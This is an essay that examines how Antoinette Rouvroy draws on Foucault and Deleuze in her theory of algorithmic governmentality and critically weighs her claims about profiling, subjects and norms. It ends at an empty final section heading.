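# How Antoinette Rouvroy uses Foucault and Deleuze in her theory of algorithmic governmentality

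## What did Foucault and Deleuze say about power, and what is Rouvroy's theory?

In political and legal philosophy, algorithmic governmentality means governing people through the automated analysis of data about them. The Belgian legal scholar and philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy developed the concept with the philosopher Thomas Berns, and they defined it in a 2013 French journal article. Much of their vocabulary comes from the French philosophers Michel Foucault (1926–1984) and Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995).

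Rouvroy came to algorithmic governmentality through her work on genetics. According to a Council of Europe biographical note, she earned a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence in 2006, held a research post at the University of Namur, and worked as an expert for the French data protection authority. Her book *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance: A Foucauldian Critique* (2007) examines how enthusiasm for predictive genetics and neoliberal government reinforced each other. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* (2016), an interview she reworked for print, Rouvroy recalls first asking how genetic tests would affect equal opportunity in the job and insurance markets. She then came to think that big data brought new ways of producing knowledge, exercising power and becoming a subject. Berns published a book on the political history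 of statistics in 2009.

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, define algorithmic governmentality as a type of rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive quantities of data. Its aim, in the English translation, is to "model, anticipate and pre-emptively affect possible behaviours". They call this rationality "(a)normative or (a)political" because it seems to involve no general norm. Nineteenth-century statisticians compared individuals with an "average man", whereas data mining, on their account, relates each person only to shifting correlations between measurements. They do not deny that human intentions lie behind the machines.

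They give an everyday example. Someone looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, sees a price of 180 euros, shops around for half an hour and returns to find that it now costs 230. The airline's site has profiled the customer as a "captive traveller" based on their browsing history and departure date. The rising price works as an alarm, and the customer buys in a hurry. The ticket still costs 180 euros from another computer. Nobody has forbidden or ordered anything, and the customer may never learn that the profile exists.

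### Foucault's terms

In *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1978 lectures at the Collège de France, Foucault described his work as an inquiry into how power operates, between whom, by what procedures and with what effects. He declined to offer a general theory of what power is. His terms for kinds of power therefore refer to families of techniques, each with its own target.

Sovereignty is the power of a ruler over subjects and territory. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault describes it as a right to "take life or let live". A king shows his power over life only by killing or choosing not to kill. Otherwise, he exercises power by taking taxes, goods, labour and blood. Foucault contrasts this with the powers that developed in Europe from the seventeenth century, which work to increase and organise the forces of the people under them.

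Foucault describes discipline as a way of training individual bodies. In his account, people in the early seventeenth century recognised a soldier by his natural bearing, but by the late eighteenth century armies believed they could train a man to have it. A French ordinance of 1764 required recruits to stand with their heels, thighs, waist and shoulders against a wall until the posture became a habit. Such drill breaks a movement into small parts, corrects each part and repeats the whole, which makes the body both more useful and more obedient. Schools, workshops and hospitals adopted similar methods.

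The best-known model of discipline is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed and Foucault (1975) analyses in *Discipline and Punish*. A ring of cells surrounds a tower. Each cell has a window on the outer side, so the light behind the prisoner makes him visible from the tower, while blinds and zig-zag passages hide the inspector. The prisoner knows that someone may be watching but never whether anyone is, so he has to behave as if someone always were, even when the tower is empty. He applies the constraint to himself, and in Foucault's phrase "he becomes the principle of his own subjection".

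The examination is another disciplinary technique. In the chapter on "correct training", Foucault says that the school test and the doctor's ward round combine surveillance and judgement. The examiner observes each person, measures them against a norm, ranks them and creates a file on them. Pupils who have sat enough examinations adopt the examiner's standard as their own and learn to mark themselves by it. Commentators call this the internalization of norms, and Rouvroy makes it central to her own short description of discipline.

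It is also an instance of subjectivation, the process by which a person becomes a subject. Foucault uses "subject" in two senses: someone under another's authority, and someone with an identity and a conscience who can say "I". He claims that being a subject in the first sense often makes a person one in the second, so power helps form selves as well as constraining them. *The History of Sexuality* uses the example of confession, in which a person who must tell the truth about his desires comes to understand himself as the owner of those desires.

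Biopolitics has a different target, the biological life of populations. Foucault opened the 1978 course by defining bio-power (a word he uses almost interchangeably with biopolitics there) as the techniques by which Western societies, from the eighteenth century on, took account of the fact that humans are a living species and made their biology a matter of political calculation. These techniques deal with matters such as birth rates, epidemics and life expectancy. Biopolitics also has a murderous side. Foucault observes that modern states wage war in the name of the survival of whole populations, whereas kings had fought to defend their own persons.

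Foucault introduced the term "governmentality" a few weeks into the course, in his lecture *Governmentality* of 1 February 1978. There it covers the institutions, calculations and tactics used to exercise a power that targets the population, with political economy as its form of knowledge and security apparatuses as its technical means. He also used the term more loosely, for any practice of "conducting the conduct" of others, and most later writers have followed the loose use. Erlenbusch-Anderson (2020) points out in *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower* that Foucault presented the course as a study of biopower, though its readers have largely focused on governmentality, security and liberalism.

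### Leprosy, plague, smallpox

Of the terms in that list, the security apparatus matters most for Rouvroy and Berns, since they place their own theory next to it. Foucault introduced it with a deliberately childish example, a law against theft. In its simplest form, the law has a prohibition and a penalty, such as hanging. It becomes part of a disciplinary mechanism with the addition of surveillance that might spot the thief beforehand and a prison regime that tries to reform him afterwards. Security begins when officials also ask what the average rate of theft is in a town, what raises it, how much theft and repression each cost, and whether it would be better to tolerate slightly more of one or the other. They now treat the thief as one item in a series of probable events, and they aim to keep theft within a tolerable range around an optimum, without expecting to abolish it.

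Foucault makes the same three-way division with diseases. He had already contrasted leprosy with plague in *Discipline and Punish*, and he added smallpox in 1978.

Medieval towns used laws and religious rituals to separate lepers from everyone else and send them away, without distinguishing one leper from another. The plague regulations of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries confined people within the town. Foucault quotes an order from the end of the seventeenth century that divides the town into quarters and has an official, the syndic, lock each household in from the outside. Every day the syndic calls the inhabitants to their windows by name and records who is ill or dead. Anyone who fails to appear must be accounted for. Foucault took the plague town as the model of a disciplined society because each person has a fixed place and an entry in a register.

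Smallpox posed a different problem in the eighteenth century. According to figures Foucault cites, two in three newborns could expect to catch it, and it caused roughly one death in eight. Inoculation, available in Western Europe from about 1720, gave healthy people a mild case to prevent a severe one. It carried its own risk, and no medical theory of the time could explain why it worked. Foucault argues that it became acceptable partly because administrators could compare the chance of dying from inoculation with the chance of dying from smallpox for each age, town and occupation. They came to see the disease as a distribution of cases across a whole population, both sick and healthy. Some groups were in more danger than others, above all children under three.

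Foucault distinguishes two ways of using a norm. Discipline starts from a model of the right result, such as the best way to load a rifle, and trains people towards it. People count as normal or abnormal according to whether they can conform. Because the norm comes first, Foucault calls this procedure "normation". Security starts from what is normal in the sense of usual. Statisticians establish the ordinary death rate from smallpox in the whole population, then the ordinary rates for groups such as infants, city dwellers, and people in a given trade. They compare these rates, and doctors try to bring the worst of them towards the general rate, which shifts as they succeed. Foucault reserves "normalization in the strict sense" for this second procedure, because it derives the norm from the observed distributions.

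Security has norms too, and they determine which groups need attention. But while a recruit has to make the posture his own, a campaign against infant smallpox can work without anyone knowing the infant mortality curve or believing in it.

Security also acts on a different object, which Foucault calls the milieu, meaning the natural and artificial surroundings in which people's actions have their effects. Governing through the milieu means changing these surroundings so that behaviour changes in response. Foucault's example is a 1750s plan for the city of Nantes, which he contrasts with Richelieu, a town built from nothing in the 1630s on a strict grid like a military camp. At Nantes the architect had to work with the existing river, islands and crowds. He planned streets wide enough to let air and merchandise through, knowing that they would also let in thieves and disease, and quays that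 could be extended as trade grew, since nobody could predict its volume. In a passage that Rouvroy and Berns quote, Foucault says that law forbids and discipline prescribes, whereas security does neither and instead responds to a reality in such a way as to cancel, limit or regulate it.

Foucault says the three mechanisms coexist rather than succeeding one another, though which one dominates, and how the others fit around it, changes over time. Public executions already had a corrective purpose, and modern crime prevention has multiplied both statutes and surveillance. In January 1978, he also called the Panopticon, which he had made famous three years earlier, modern in one sense and "completely archaic" in another, because even the earliest sovereigns dreamed of seeing everything from a central point. Governing a population doesn't require seeing everything, since it relies on knowledge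 of rates and tendencies and can leave most individual acts alone.

### Deleuze's Postscript

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, Deleuze (1990) asked what comes after discipline. He presented the text as a reading of Foucault from its first sentence. Foucault, he wrote, analysed the disciplinary societies brilliantly but also knew that they would not last, and saw "control" as the immediate future. The name comes from the novelist William Burroughs. According to the Deleuze archive at Purdue University, the text originated in two April 1986 sessions of Deleuze's seminar on Foucault. It first appeared in the French magazine *L'Autre Journal* in May 1990, and the American journal *October* printed the English version in 1992. The text is only about 2,400 words long, five pages in *October*, but later writers have relied on it heavily.

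In this account, disciplinary societies move people through a series of closed spaces: the family, school, barracks, factory, and sometimes the hospital or prison. Each has its own rules, and people start again from zero in each one. Deleuze thought all these institutions were in terminal crisis, despite the reforms their administrators announced. Control, by contrast, operates in open spaces and never ends. The company replaces the factory, continuous training replaces the school, and continuous assessment replaces the examination.

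Deleuze compares an enclosure to a mould that gives everyone who passes through it a fixed shape. He calls control a modulation, like a mould that keeps changing its own shape. His clearest example is wages. The factory kept wages steady and gathered its workers into a single body, which made them easier to supervise and let unions organise them. The company continually adjusts each salary through bonuses and contests, which sets colleagues against one another and divides each of them inwardly.

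Identification also changes. Disciplinary institutions identify a person by a signature, which marks the individual, and a number, which gives the individual's place in a mass. Control needs only a code that opens or refuses access. In French, Deleuze plays on *mot d'ordre* (a command or slogan), which he associates with discipline, and *mot de passe* (a password), which he associates with control. The old pairing of individual and mass disappears too. "Individuals have become 'dividuals'", Deleuze writes, and masses have become samples, data, markets or "banks". He does not define "dividual", a word Rouvroy would later adopt, but his medical example makes its sense fairly clear. A new medicine "without doctor or patient" picks out people at risk and deals with coded material taken from them, not with the sick person as a whole.

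In the essay, Deleuze describes a city imagined by Félix Guattari, the psychoanalyst with whom he wrote several books. People there leave their apartment, street or neighbourhood by using an electronic card that raises a barrier, but the card might not work on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze comments that "what counts is not the barrier but the computer", which tracks where each person is, permitted or not. Residents can go anywhere until the card fails, and they don't need to have learned any rule. Deleuze attributes the change to a mutation of capitalism, from owning factories to selling services and buying shares, in which "man in debt" replaces man enclosed. He thinks computers express this form of society rather than cause it.

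Deleuze reads Foucault loosely in the essay. He cites no text for the prediction he attributes to Foucault, and he does not use the words "security" or "population", the central terms of Foucault's 1978 lectures, which were not published in full until 2004. Deleuze also writes that control societies are "in the process of replacing" disciplinary ones, although Foucault had warned against this kind of succession. Deleuze does allow that older methods from the age of sovereignty may return in modified form.

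## Is algorithmic governmentality a new form of power or one that Foucault had already described?

Rouvroy has answered this question in several ways, alone and with Berns. Between 2010 and 2016 she first presented algorithmic governmentality as incommensurable with the arts of government Foucault had studied, and then, in 2013, as a variant of his security apparatuses. She also presented it as a successor to all the forms of power he described, and as no longer a form of biopolitics. The 2013 version fits Foucault's lectures best and makes the most modest claim to novelty.

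### From "incommensurable" to a kind of security

Rouvroy and Berns made their boldest claim first, in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), where they call algorithmic governmentality "incommensurable" with four arts of government from Foucault's 1978 lectures: the pastorate, reason of state, police and liberalism. The pastorate is the Christian model of a shepherd caring for each member of a flock. Reason of state makes the state's strength the goal of government, and "police" is the old name for the detailed administration of a population's welfare. Liberalism governs by arranging the conditions in which people pursue their own interests.

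Rouvroy and Berns have two main reasons for separating algorithmic government from earlier forms of power. First, it tries to structure what people could do before they do it, whereas earlier governments constrained bodies and controlled territory. Second, it deals with scattered, changing fragments of a person's life and can ignore the rest, whereas liberalism dealt with a unified individual who had understanding and a will.

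The argument about time is weak as a contrast with Foucault, because the security apparatuses he described already dealt with events that had not happened, such as the growth of trade at Nantes or the deaths of children who had not yet caught smallpox. In a 1982 essay he defined governing as structuring the possible field of other people's actions, and Rouvroy and Berns describe the aim of government in almost the same words. Their list of incommensurable arts also leaves out the security apparatuses, although Foucault regarded these as the technical means of liberal government. Even in 2010, they kept his principle that producing knowledge and exercising power are inseparable, and wrote that the new power confirms it.

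By 2013, Rouvroy and Berns had moved much closer to Foucault. They write that algorithmic governmentality corresponds "fairly well" to what he meant by a security apparatus, and they quote his account of regulating a milieu so that people, goods and air can circulate. In a footnote, they place it within his third model of power, after law and discipline, and suggest that it opens "new ruptures" inside that model.

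The article describes several changes that could count as such ruptures. One is in how statistics are produced. The French historian of statistics Alain Desrosières argued that statistics rest on conventions. Before anyone can count the unemployed, for instance, people have to agree on who is unemployed, and they can reopen that agreement later. Older statistics tested a hypothesis someone had already formed, whereas data mining generates hypotheses from unsorted data, which leaves the public with less to argue about. Another change is in the milieu. The architect at Nantes could widen a street, but an environment full of sensors collects data on the people in it and keeps adjusting to them.

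The shift from groups to individuals may also be new. Rouvroy illustrates it with insurance in her *Revue nouvelle* interview. In an "actuarial" society, the insured share the cost of bad luck, or the state covers it. Big data seem to make it possible to assign each person their own "real cost" in advance, so people no longer have a reason to share risks. She calls this a post-actuarial society.

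Rouvroy's example of consumer credit suggests an important change in how institutions form groups, but one that can happen within Foucault's model of security. The lender judges an applicant by the proportion of bad payers among people who live in the same type of neighbourhood, use the same type of shop or visit the same online forums. This is still a comparison of rates between groups, as with the smallpox figures for each age, town and occupation, but the groups are now opaque and have no name. An applicant who suspects discrimination by sex or religion can challenge it, but may never discover that the lender has grouped them with the customers of a certain supermarket.

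### The missing disease

In the same interview, Rouvroy says that algorithmic governmentality succeeds sovereignty, discipline and biopower "in a way", without completely replacing them. This is close to Foucault's own view that different mechanisms coexist. She says the biopolitics Foucault described targeted the foreigner, the plague, mental illness and leprosy, whereas algorithmic governmentality targets uncertainty itself, or "the excess of the possible over the probable".

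Her list doesn't match Foucault's scheme, in which leprosy stood for exclusion and plague for discipline. She leaves out smallpox, which he linked to security.

The omission matters because smallpox inoculation is the nearest precedent for what Rouvroy considers new. Officials relied on figures without knowing why inoculation worked, and they were also managing uncertainty. Rouvroy similarly argues that data analysis gives up the search for causes and relies on correlations.

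Part of Rouvroy's contrast with Foucault holds up. She uses "the excess of the possible over the probable" to mean events that no calculation of probabilities captures. The officials Foucault describes tolerated some theft or illness, whereas pre-emption is meant to make an event certain or impossible. Rouvroy and Berns had already argued in 2013 that systems for detecting fraud or terrorism are meant to catch every true case, however many false alarms they raise. Under Foucault's security apparatus, officials would include the cost of those false alarms in their calculations. If Rouvroy and Berns are right about how such systems work, the systems depart from his model. But their description probably doesn't fit every system. A bank that blocks too many honest customers loses business, so it has good reason to count its false alarms.

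Rouvroy herself finds another precedent in Foucault's 1963 book *The Birth of the Clinic*. Eighteenth-century doctors began by asking "What is the matter with you?" and later ones asked "Where does it hurt?" Patients' accounts of their illness lost authority to what the doctor could observe. Genetics then shifted attention from visible tissue to the genotype. With big data, she argues, data replace both the person's experience and the body as evidence. She therefore describes this way of knowing people without listening to them as "not absolutely new", though it now reaches much further.

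### Has power left life behind?

Rouvroy moves furthest from biopolitics in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2016), though she calls her intuitions there preliminary and uncertain. She accepts that government by data shares some traits with biopolitics, above all its reliance on statistics. But biopower worked to sustain and multiply life, whereas she argues that algorithmic governmentality operates on a digital terrain closed in on itself and is indifferent to ageing, exhausted resources and death. It governs networks of data rather than mortal people who can suffer and answer for what they do.

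Some of her own examples count against this. The 2013 article lists decisions about surgery and the pricing of insurance among the uses of profiling. In a 2014 seminar talk, published with the discussion that followed as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2016), she imagines life insurers searching online forums for victims of domestic violence. The insurer would take a close interest in death, treating someone at risk of dying early as "almost already dead" and refusing cover. Rouvroy could reply that the insurer only wants to avoid a cost, whereas the purpose of biopower was to keep people alive. That would be a change in the purpose of power, but biological life would still be one of its objects.

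Gamez (2023), in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, argues that the power exercised through data is continuous with biopolitics. He disagrees with the philosopher Colin Koopman, who believes that birth certificates, personality tests and racial data in property markets created a distinct "infopower" that ties people to their data. Gamez's reasons also bear on Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic governmentality is new. He points out that Foucault extended biopolitics beyond biology in his lectures of 1978 and 1979, to include liberal government and the management of risk.

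Gamez also draws on the historian Daniel Bouk, who found that insurers were compiling numerical records of individuals well over a century ago. Some wanted to divide people into ever finer classes, ideally until each person had their own risk assessment, while others wanted larger groups in which individual differences would even out. Some insurers had therefore long wanted to calculate the individual "real cost" that Rouvroy calls post-actuarial.

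Gamez warns against declaring a new form of power whenever a new technique appears. Email changed how people communicate, but he thinks speaking of "mailpower" would trivialise the analysis. In his view, a form of power involves its own way of knowing and its own kind of self. He argues that big data have changed both, yet he still calls the result biopolitics. By his own standard, Rouvroy's case for a new form of power is stronger than he allows.

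### The contrast with neoliberalism

In *The Birth of Biopolitics*, his 1979 lectures, Foucault describes how American neoliberal economists see each person as an "entrepreneur of himself" who treats skills, health and education as capital and decisions about them as investments. The standard example is the economist Gary Becker's theory of human capital. Rouvroy uses it to illustrate neoliberal power, which she distinguishes from algorithmic governmentality. The definitions of biopower she quotes beside it concern births, deaths and illness, and come from Foucault's texts of 1976, three years before he lectured on Becker.

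The literary scholar Shapiro (2019), in *Foucault, Neoliberalism, Algorithmic Governmentality, and the Loss of Liberal Culture*, explains Rouvroy's contrast between neoliberal and algorithmic government in more detail. Following the philosopher Guillaume Le Blanc, Rouvroy holds that neoliberal government produces the subjects it needs. It urges them to maximise their performance and enjoyment in a never-ending project of "becoming themselves", so they constantly assess and manage their own lives. Algorithmic government does not need this effort. Rouvroy's model is what IBM calls autonomic computing, in which systems carry out what a user wants without involving the user in how they do it.

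In the *Revue nouvelle* interview, Rouvroy says that algorithms give neoliberal policies especially powerful tools, in part because people hardly notice them. In the article on capitalism and neoliberalism, she argues that algorithmic governmentality "purifies" neoliberalism of whatever might interrupt it. She lists the physical world, life with its births and deaths, and subjects who can hold back from doing everything they are capable of. For example, software can keep ranking an employee against colleagues even if the employee refuses to compete with them.

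Rouvroy also concedes that algorithmic government "produces" a peculiar kind of subjectivity. People become comparable and interchangeable, and compete with everyone else through data about their reputation and risk, without any shared norm of merit or need. The competition Foucault found in neoliberalism therefore continues, but profiled people, unlike the entrepreneur, don't have to take part in it knowingly.

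### The lecture of 21 March 1979

Foucault had already come close to this idea. In his lecture of 21 March 1979, he discussed how American economists analyse crime. They ask how changes in penalties, the risk of arrest or the price of drugs would alter the number of offences, rather than what is wrong with the offender. Foucault saw in this the outline of a society that intervenes in people's environment instead of subjugating them internally. In the passages Shapiro quotes, neoliberalism replaces a standardising, hierarchical individualisation with "an environmentalism open to unknowns", which changes the terms of the game rather than the player's mentality.

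By 1979 Foucault had already described a power that works through the environment without having to reform anyone's mind, so much of Rouvroy's account is not new.

In Rouvroy's examples, the environment influences people in a way Foucault had not described. A higher penalty gives the calculating offender in the economists' model a reason to think again, whereas the customer buying a flight to Pisa sees the price jump and buys before thinking. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a week after the March lecture Foucault observed that Becker's definition of economic behaviour covers any conduct that responds systematically to changes in the environment, whether or not it is rational. He connected this with the behavioural techniques of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner.

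Shapiro nevertheless sees algorithmic governmentality as a new phase of neoliberalism, beginning around the 2010s. He argues that players of the earlier neoliberal game could learn its rules, whereas feedback keeps changing the algorithmic game and nobody publishes its rules. His example is the American retailer Target, which inferred from purchases that a customer or someone in her family was pregnant. Shapiro thinks Target mainly wanted to learn how to break shoppers' habits, so that they would approach the store on each visit as if for the first time.

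His point about changing rules is weaker than it seems, because he says elsewhere in the chapter that the rules of neoliberal government were already being constantly adjusted. The secrecy of the rules is more plausibly new. Rouvroy and Berns distinguish information about a person, which that person can usually see, from the knowledge in a profile, which the person usually can't see. Unlike a fine, which deters people only if they know about it, a profile can affect people who don't know it exists.

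Domiciano argues in *Governamentalidade e governamentalidade algorítmica*, published in the Brazilian journal *Peri*, that the problems of government have stayed the same while the means have changed. Governmentality and algorithmic governmentality both deal with circulation, the milieu, risk prediction and political economy. But data now circulate alongside people and goods, part of the milieu is digital, and profiles replace legal subjects and trained bodies.

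Domiciano also fills in some of the history between the eighteenth century and big data with cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others developed in the 1940s. It allowed researchers to describe organisms, computers and societies in the same terms, as systems that exchange information and correct themselves through feedback. On this account, algorithmic governmentality developed over decades. The break Domiciano stresses most is between traditional statistics, which began from a prior norm, and algorithms, which find correlations in the data. But Foucault's security apparatus already derived its norms from observed distributions, so this contrast separates algorithms from discipline better than from security.

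### Regimes of truth

Rouvroy makes a different case for novelty in her 2014 talk at a seminar organised by the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. The organisers had given her the title "The digital regime of truth". Foucault used "regime of truth" to mean the processes that establish what people take to be true. Rouvroy stresses that these processes oblige individuals to perform certain acts, such as confessing or testifying, under set conditions and with set effects. She cites Foucault's Louvain lectures, *Wrong-Doing, Truth-Telling*, in which a person who avows an act becomes, through the avowal, the one who did it.

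Profiling requires no such act. Rouvroy says, "The machine answers in your place" (Rouvroy and Stiegler). Profiling's conclusions have to be useful but don't have to pass any test of truth. She therefore sees a crisis of regimes of truth rather than a new regime. To show what people lose, she mentions the philosopher Louis Althusser, who killed his wife and never stood trial. She reads his autobiography as a reflection on losing the chance to recognise himself in his own act.

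Stiegler was not convinced by Rouvroy's use of Foucault. He doubted that algorithmic governmentality, as she described it, was a regime of truth, and he thought Foucault had not conceived of the question in that way. For Stiegler, the essential point was the difference between fact and law, or between how the world is and what people promise one another it should be.

He also thought Foucault had left the concept underdeveloped and proposed connecting it with the technical means of recording thought. Alphabetic writing, for example, let the Greek geometer Thales set down his reasoning and check it step by step. This offers an alternative to Rouvroy's diagnosis, since digital records could change how people establish truth, as writing did, without ending regimes of truth.

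Rouvroy answered that she was a lawyer and "not an exegete of Foucault", and felt no duty to be faithful to him. She preferred to invert his ideas, saying that discipline made bodies docile to a norm, whereas algorithmic governmentality makes norms docile to the body. This is a fair defence of borrowing freely from a philosopher, but it gives less support to her claim to have found something outside his theory, because that claim depends on what the theory contained.

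Foucault's 1979 lectures weaken her position on this point. He describes the market, as liberals understood it, as a place of "veridiction", where free exchange reveals the true price of goods without buyers and sellers having to confess or testify. If prices can establish a truth in this way, correlations might too, and Gamez describes big data as bringing a new form of veridiction. Rouvroy's own wording also varies. The 2013 article uses the phrase "new digital regime of truth", and in the 2014 discussion she refers to an algorithmic or statistical regime of truth alongside the legal one.

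Her argument is more persuasive about institutions that used to depend on what people said about themselves, such as the courts. She discusses software that advises judges on early release by comparing prisoners with profiles of typical reoffenders. A judge can still listen to the prisoner and reject the recommendation, but then has to take personal responsibility if the prisoner offends again.

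## Why does Rouvroy hold that algorithmic power needs no internalized norms and no subjects?

Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic power needs no subjects depends on her idea of what a subject is. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) draws on Althusser, who held that people become subjects when an ideology addresses them as subjects, and on the American philosopher Judith Butler, for whom people constitute themselves by giving an account of themselves, true or not. People who are never asked for an account therefore miss a chance to become subjects. Rouvroy calls algorithmic governmentality "without subject" because it can operate without anyone being asked for such an account.

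Rouvroy makes one claim about what profiling needs and another about what it does to people. The first could be true even if the second is false. Profiling might work without anyone knowing a norm, adopting it or answering for themselves, and still turn people into subjects of some kind.

### How profiling bypasses the person

Rouvroy and Berns divide algorithmic governmentality into three stages: collecting data, mining them for correlations, and acting on behaviour. They argue that each stage bypasses the person. In practice the stages overlap, because people's responses to a profile supply new data.

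Organisations collect much of the data by default, before anyone knows how the data will be used. A purchase, a journey or the choice of a word leaves a record. Rouvroy and Berns say that people abandon such data more than they hand them over. People decide very little when they leave traces online, whereas they know when they are giving information to a census taker and can refuse or lie. Nobody steals the data either, so there is no theft to resist, and each item looks too trivial to protect. Software can also turn facial movements into data about emotions, so a shop can measure a product's appeal without asking customers what they think.

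Rouvroy adds that these data differ from traces in the usual sense, such as a footprint, which keeps the shape of a particular foot. A click loses its link with a particular person once a company strips it of its context and pools it with data from many other people. It then becomes a signal that triggers a calculation, whatever it meant to the person who clicked.

Mining the data produces knowledge that Rouvroy calls "data behaviourism", because it predicts what people will do without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. She doesn't deny that people have motives, but argues that institutions have become less willing to use motives and causes to explain and predict what people do. The patterns are "supra-individual": a correlation between late fare searches and high spending, say, would describe a set of travellers and nobody in particular. The data that place one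 traveller in the set are "infra-individual", fragments that reveal little about her, so the traveller herself appears at neither level.

Institutions deal with a person's "statistical double", the bundle of correlations that stands in for her. The pupil in Foucault's account of the examination also had a kind of double in the school's files, but he knew his marks and could be proud or ashamed of them. Rouvroy and Berns worry less about the theft of secrets than about people having no relationship with their double, even though others need only the double to act on them. The European data protection directive of 1995 gave people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, but it covered only data about identifiable persons, and profiling can work with anonymous data.

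In the last stage, an institution matches someone to a profile and adjusts their surroundings, such as the price they see or how a site presents a product. Rouvroy and Berns expect these adjustments to increasingly replace direct constraint, making disobedience improbable and punishment unnecessary.

### Laws, averages and profiles

With the older statistics, people at least had something to measure themselves against. Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician who devised the "average man", wrote that an individual with all the average man's qualities would represent everything great, beautiful and good, but that people resemble him only in some respects. His average was therefore an ideal as well as a description, and since nobody matched it fully, anyone could object to being compared with it.

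A profile seems to give a person nothing to object to, because it comes from their own behaviour and changes with it. Rouvroy and Berns suggest that refusing to be governed might now amount to refusing oneself. But they think the norm only appears to be tailored to the individual. In their view, what companies call personalisation is a very fine division of the market, used to fit customers' desires to what is on sale.

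The contrast with law matters more to Rouvroy. She borrows from Bentham, the designer of the Panopticon, the idea that a legal rule contains two laws. In the case of theft, one forbids citizens to steal, and the other requires the judge to punish those who do. The threat of punishment gives a would-be thief a reason not to steal but leaves him able to do so. Rouvroy counts this unused ability, which she calls virtual, as part of what makes someone a subject.

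Berns (2013), in *Rendre la révolte impossible*, argues that lawmakers build the possibility of disobedience into the law. They publish a rule before it applies, attach a penalty to it and guarantee the accused a fair trial, and none of this would make sense if nobody could break the rule. The argument about the rule continues at the trial, with the person who broke it taking part. When norms come from data, by contrast, Berns argues that a departure from the norm leads at once to a revision of the norm, so the departure no longer counts as disobedience.

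Drink-driving illustrates the difference between law and pre-emption. Under a law, a driver can break the rule and then explain to a court that he was taking an injured friend to hospital. If a device detects alcohol on his breath and blocks the engine, he can't break the rule, so he has no chance to explain himself in court. This is why Rouvroy defends the slowness and inefficiency of legal procedure. Delay gives people time to contest a norm and to explain why they acted as they did.

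But the blocked engine also shows that pre-emption doesn't require data mining. Locks and walls have always made acts impossible without involving anyone's conscience. With profiling, the obstacle can also differ from person to person and change without notice. Rouvroy also describes the law at its best. Her contrast fits a contested trial much better than other parts of the legal system, since police can detain suspects before trial and many defendants plead guilty without telling their story to anyone.

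### The flight to Pisa

Rouvroy and Berns use the example of a flight from Brussels to Pisa to show how a profile can bypass a person's judgement. In their account, the customer's browsing history and a departure date three days away show that the customer really needs the ticket and will pay 50 euros more, a rise of 28 per cent. Fearing that the price will keep rising, the customer buys by reflex, without forming a considered wish to buy.

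They offer this as a fairly trivial illustration, without naming the airline, and introduce the figures with "let's say". Thomas Vissers and colleagues (2014), in *Crying Wolf?*, ran a three-week experiment that gave airlines many opportunities to charge different customer profiles different fares, and found no evidence of systematic price discrimination. Some fares were so volatile that it was hard to tell what had caused a given change. An airline may raise a price for everybody as cheap seats sell out, and a customer who checks twice may mistake this for a response to his own search.

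In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy sets aside whether profiling works and asks what people stop doing for themselves when they rely on it. That is a reasonable limit for a philosopher to set, but the Pisa example still depends on the profile working. If the fare rose for everybody, the profile did not cause the purchase.

Even if the airline did everything Rouvroy and Berns describe, the example would fall short of pre-emption. The customer can still decline to buy, and Rouvroy and Berns explain how to get the old price back by changing computers. The purchase also does not look much like a reflex, because the customer has compared offers and reasons from the price rise, though hastily and with poor information, that waiting will cost more. A footnote in Rouvroy's chapter mentions Farecast, a service in Microsoft's Bing search engine that examined 225 billion flight and price records and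 gave travellers predictions they could use in deliberating about when to buy.

### Do people conform less when they can't see the norm?

If a norm can govern people who don't know it, they have no reason to adjust to it in advance. Rouvroy draws this conclusion in disagreement with part of the research on surveillance. She argues that visible surveillance creates norms that people can broadly understand and compare themselves with, so they adapt. Profiling gives them no such norm, so it reduces the risk of "anticipative conformity" and of chilling effects, in which people give up lawful activities for fear that someone is watching.

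The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff thinks the opposite. Warnsholdt explains in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?* (2021) that Zuboff believes commercial surveillance now reaches into every part of life and that people respond with "anticipatory conformity".

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the American National Security Agency, and views then fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. The counts can't show why any particular reader stayed away, but the timing suggests that many people began avoiding subjects that might look suspicious, though hardly any of them can have known what the agency was looking for.

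Hatim Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, followed freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years through interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. The platform scored the freelancers but hid how its algorithm calculated the score. They felt controlled by the score even though they couldn't work out its criteria. Some experimented with ways to raise it, and others reduced their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and on whether their score had already dropped.

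Rouvroy could reply that both studies involve something visible, a front-page scandal in one and a number on a screen in the other, and that people can't be intimidated by a profile they don't suspect exists. *Everyday digital traces* (Armstrong et al., 2023) gives this reply some support. Participants played a fictional character, Alex Smith, and reflected on the data Alex had left online. One of the paper's main findings concerns the "haunting" effects of surveillance by peers, whom people can probably picture more easily than a correlation in a database.

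The reply defends only part of her claim. She had tied conformity to norms that people can understand, but Rahman's freelancers adapted to one they could not. Profiling is also less secret than when she wrote. According to the introduction to Green European Journal's *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, a 2020 interview with Rouvroy, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and new European data law had made the public more aware of the risks of big data. Her claim holds for profiles that people don't suspect, but fewer profiles go unsuspected once people assume that every site is profiling them.

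### What is left of "without subject"?

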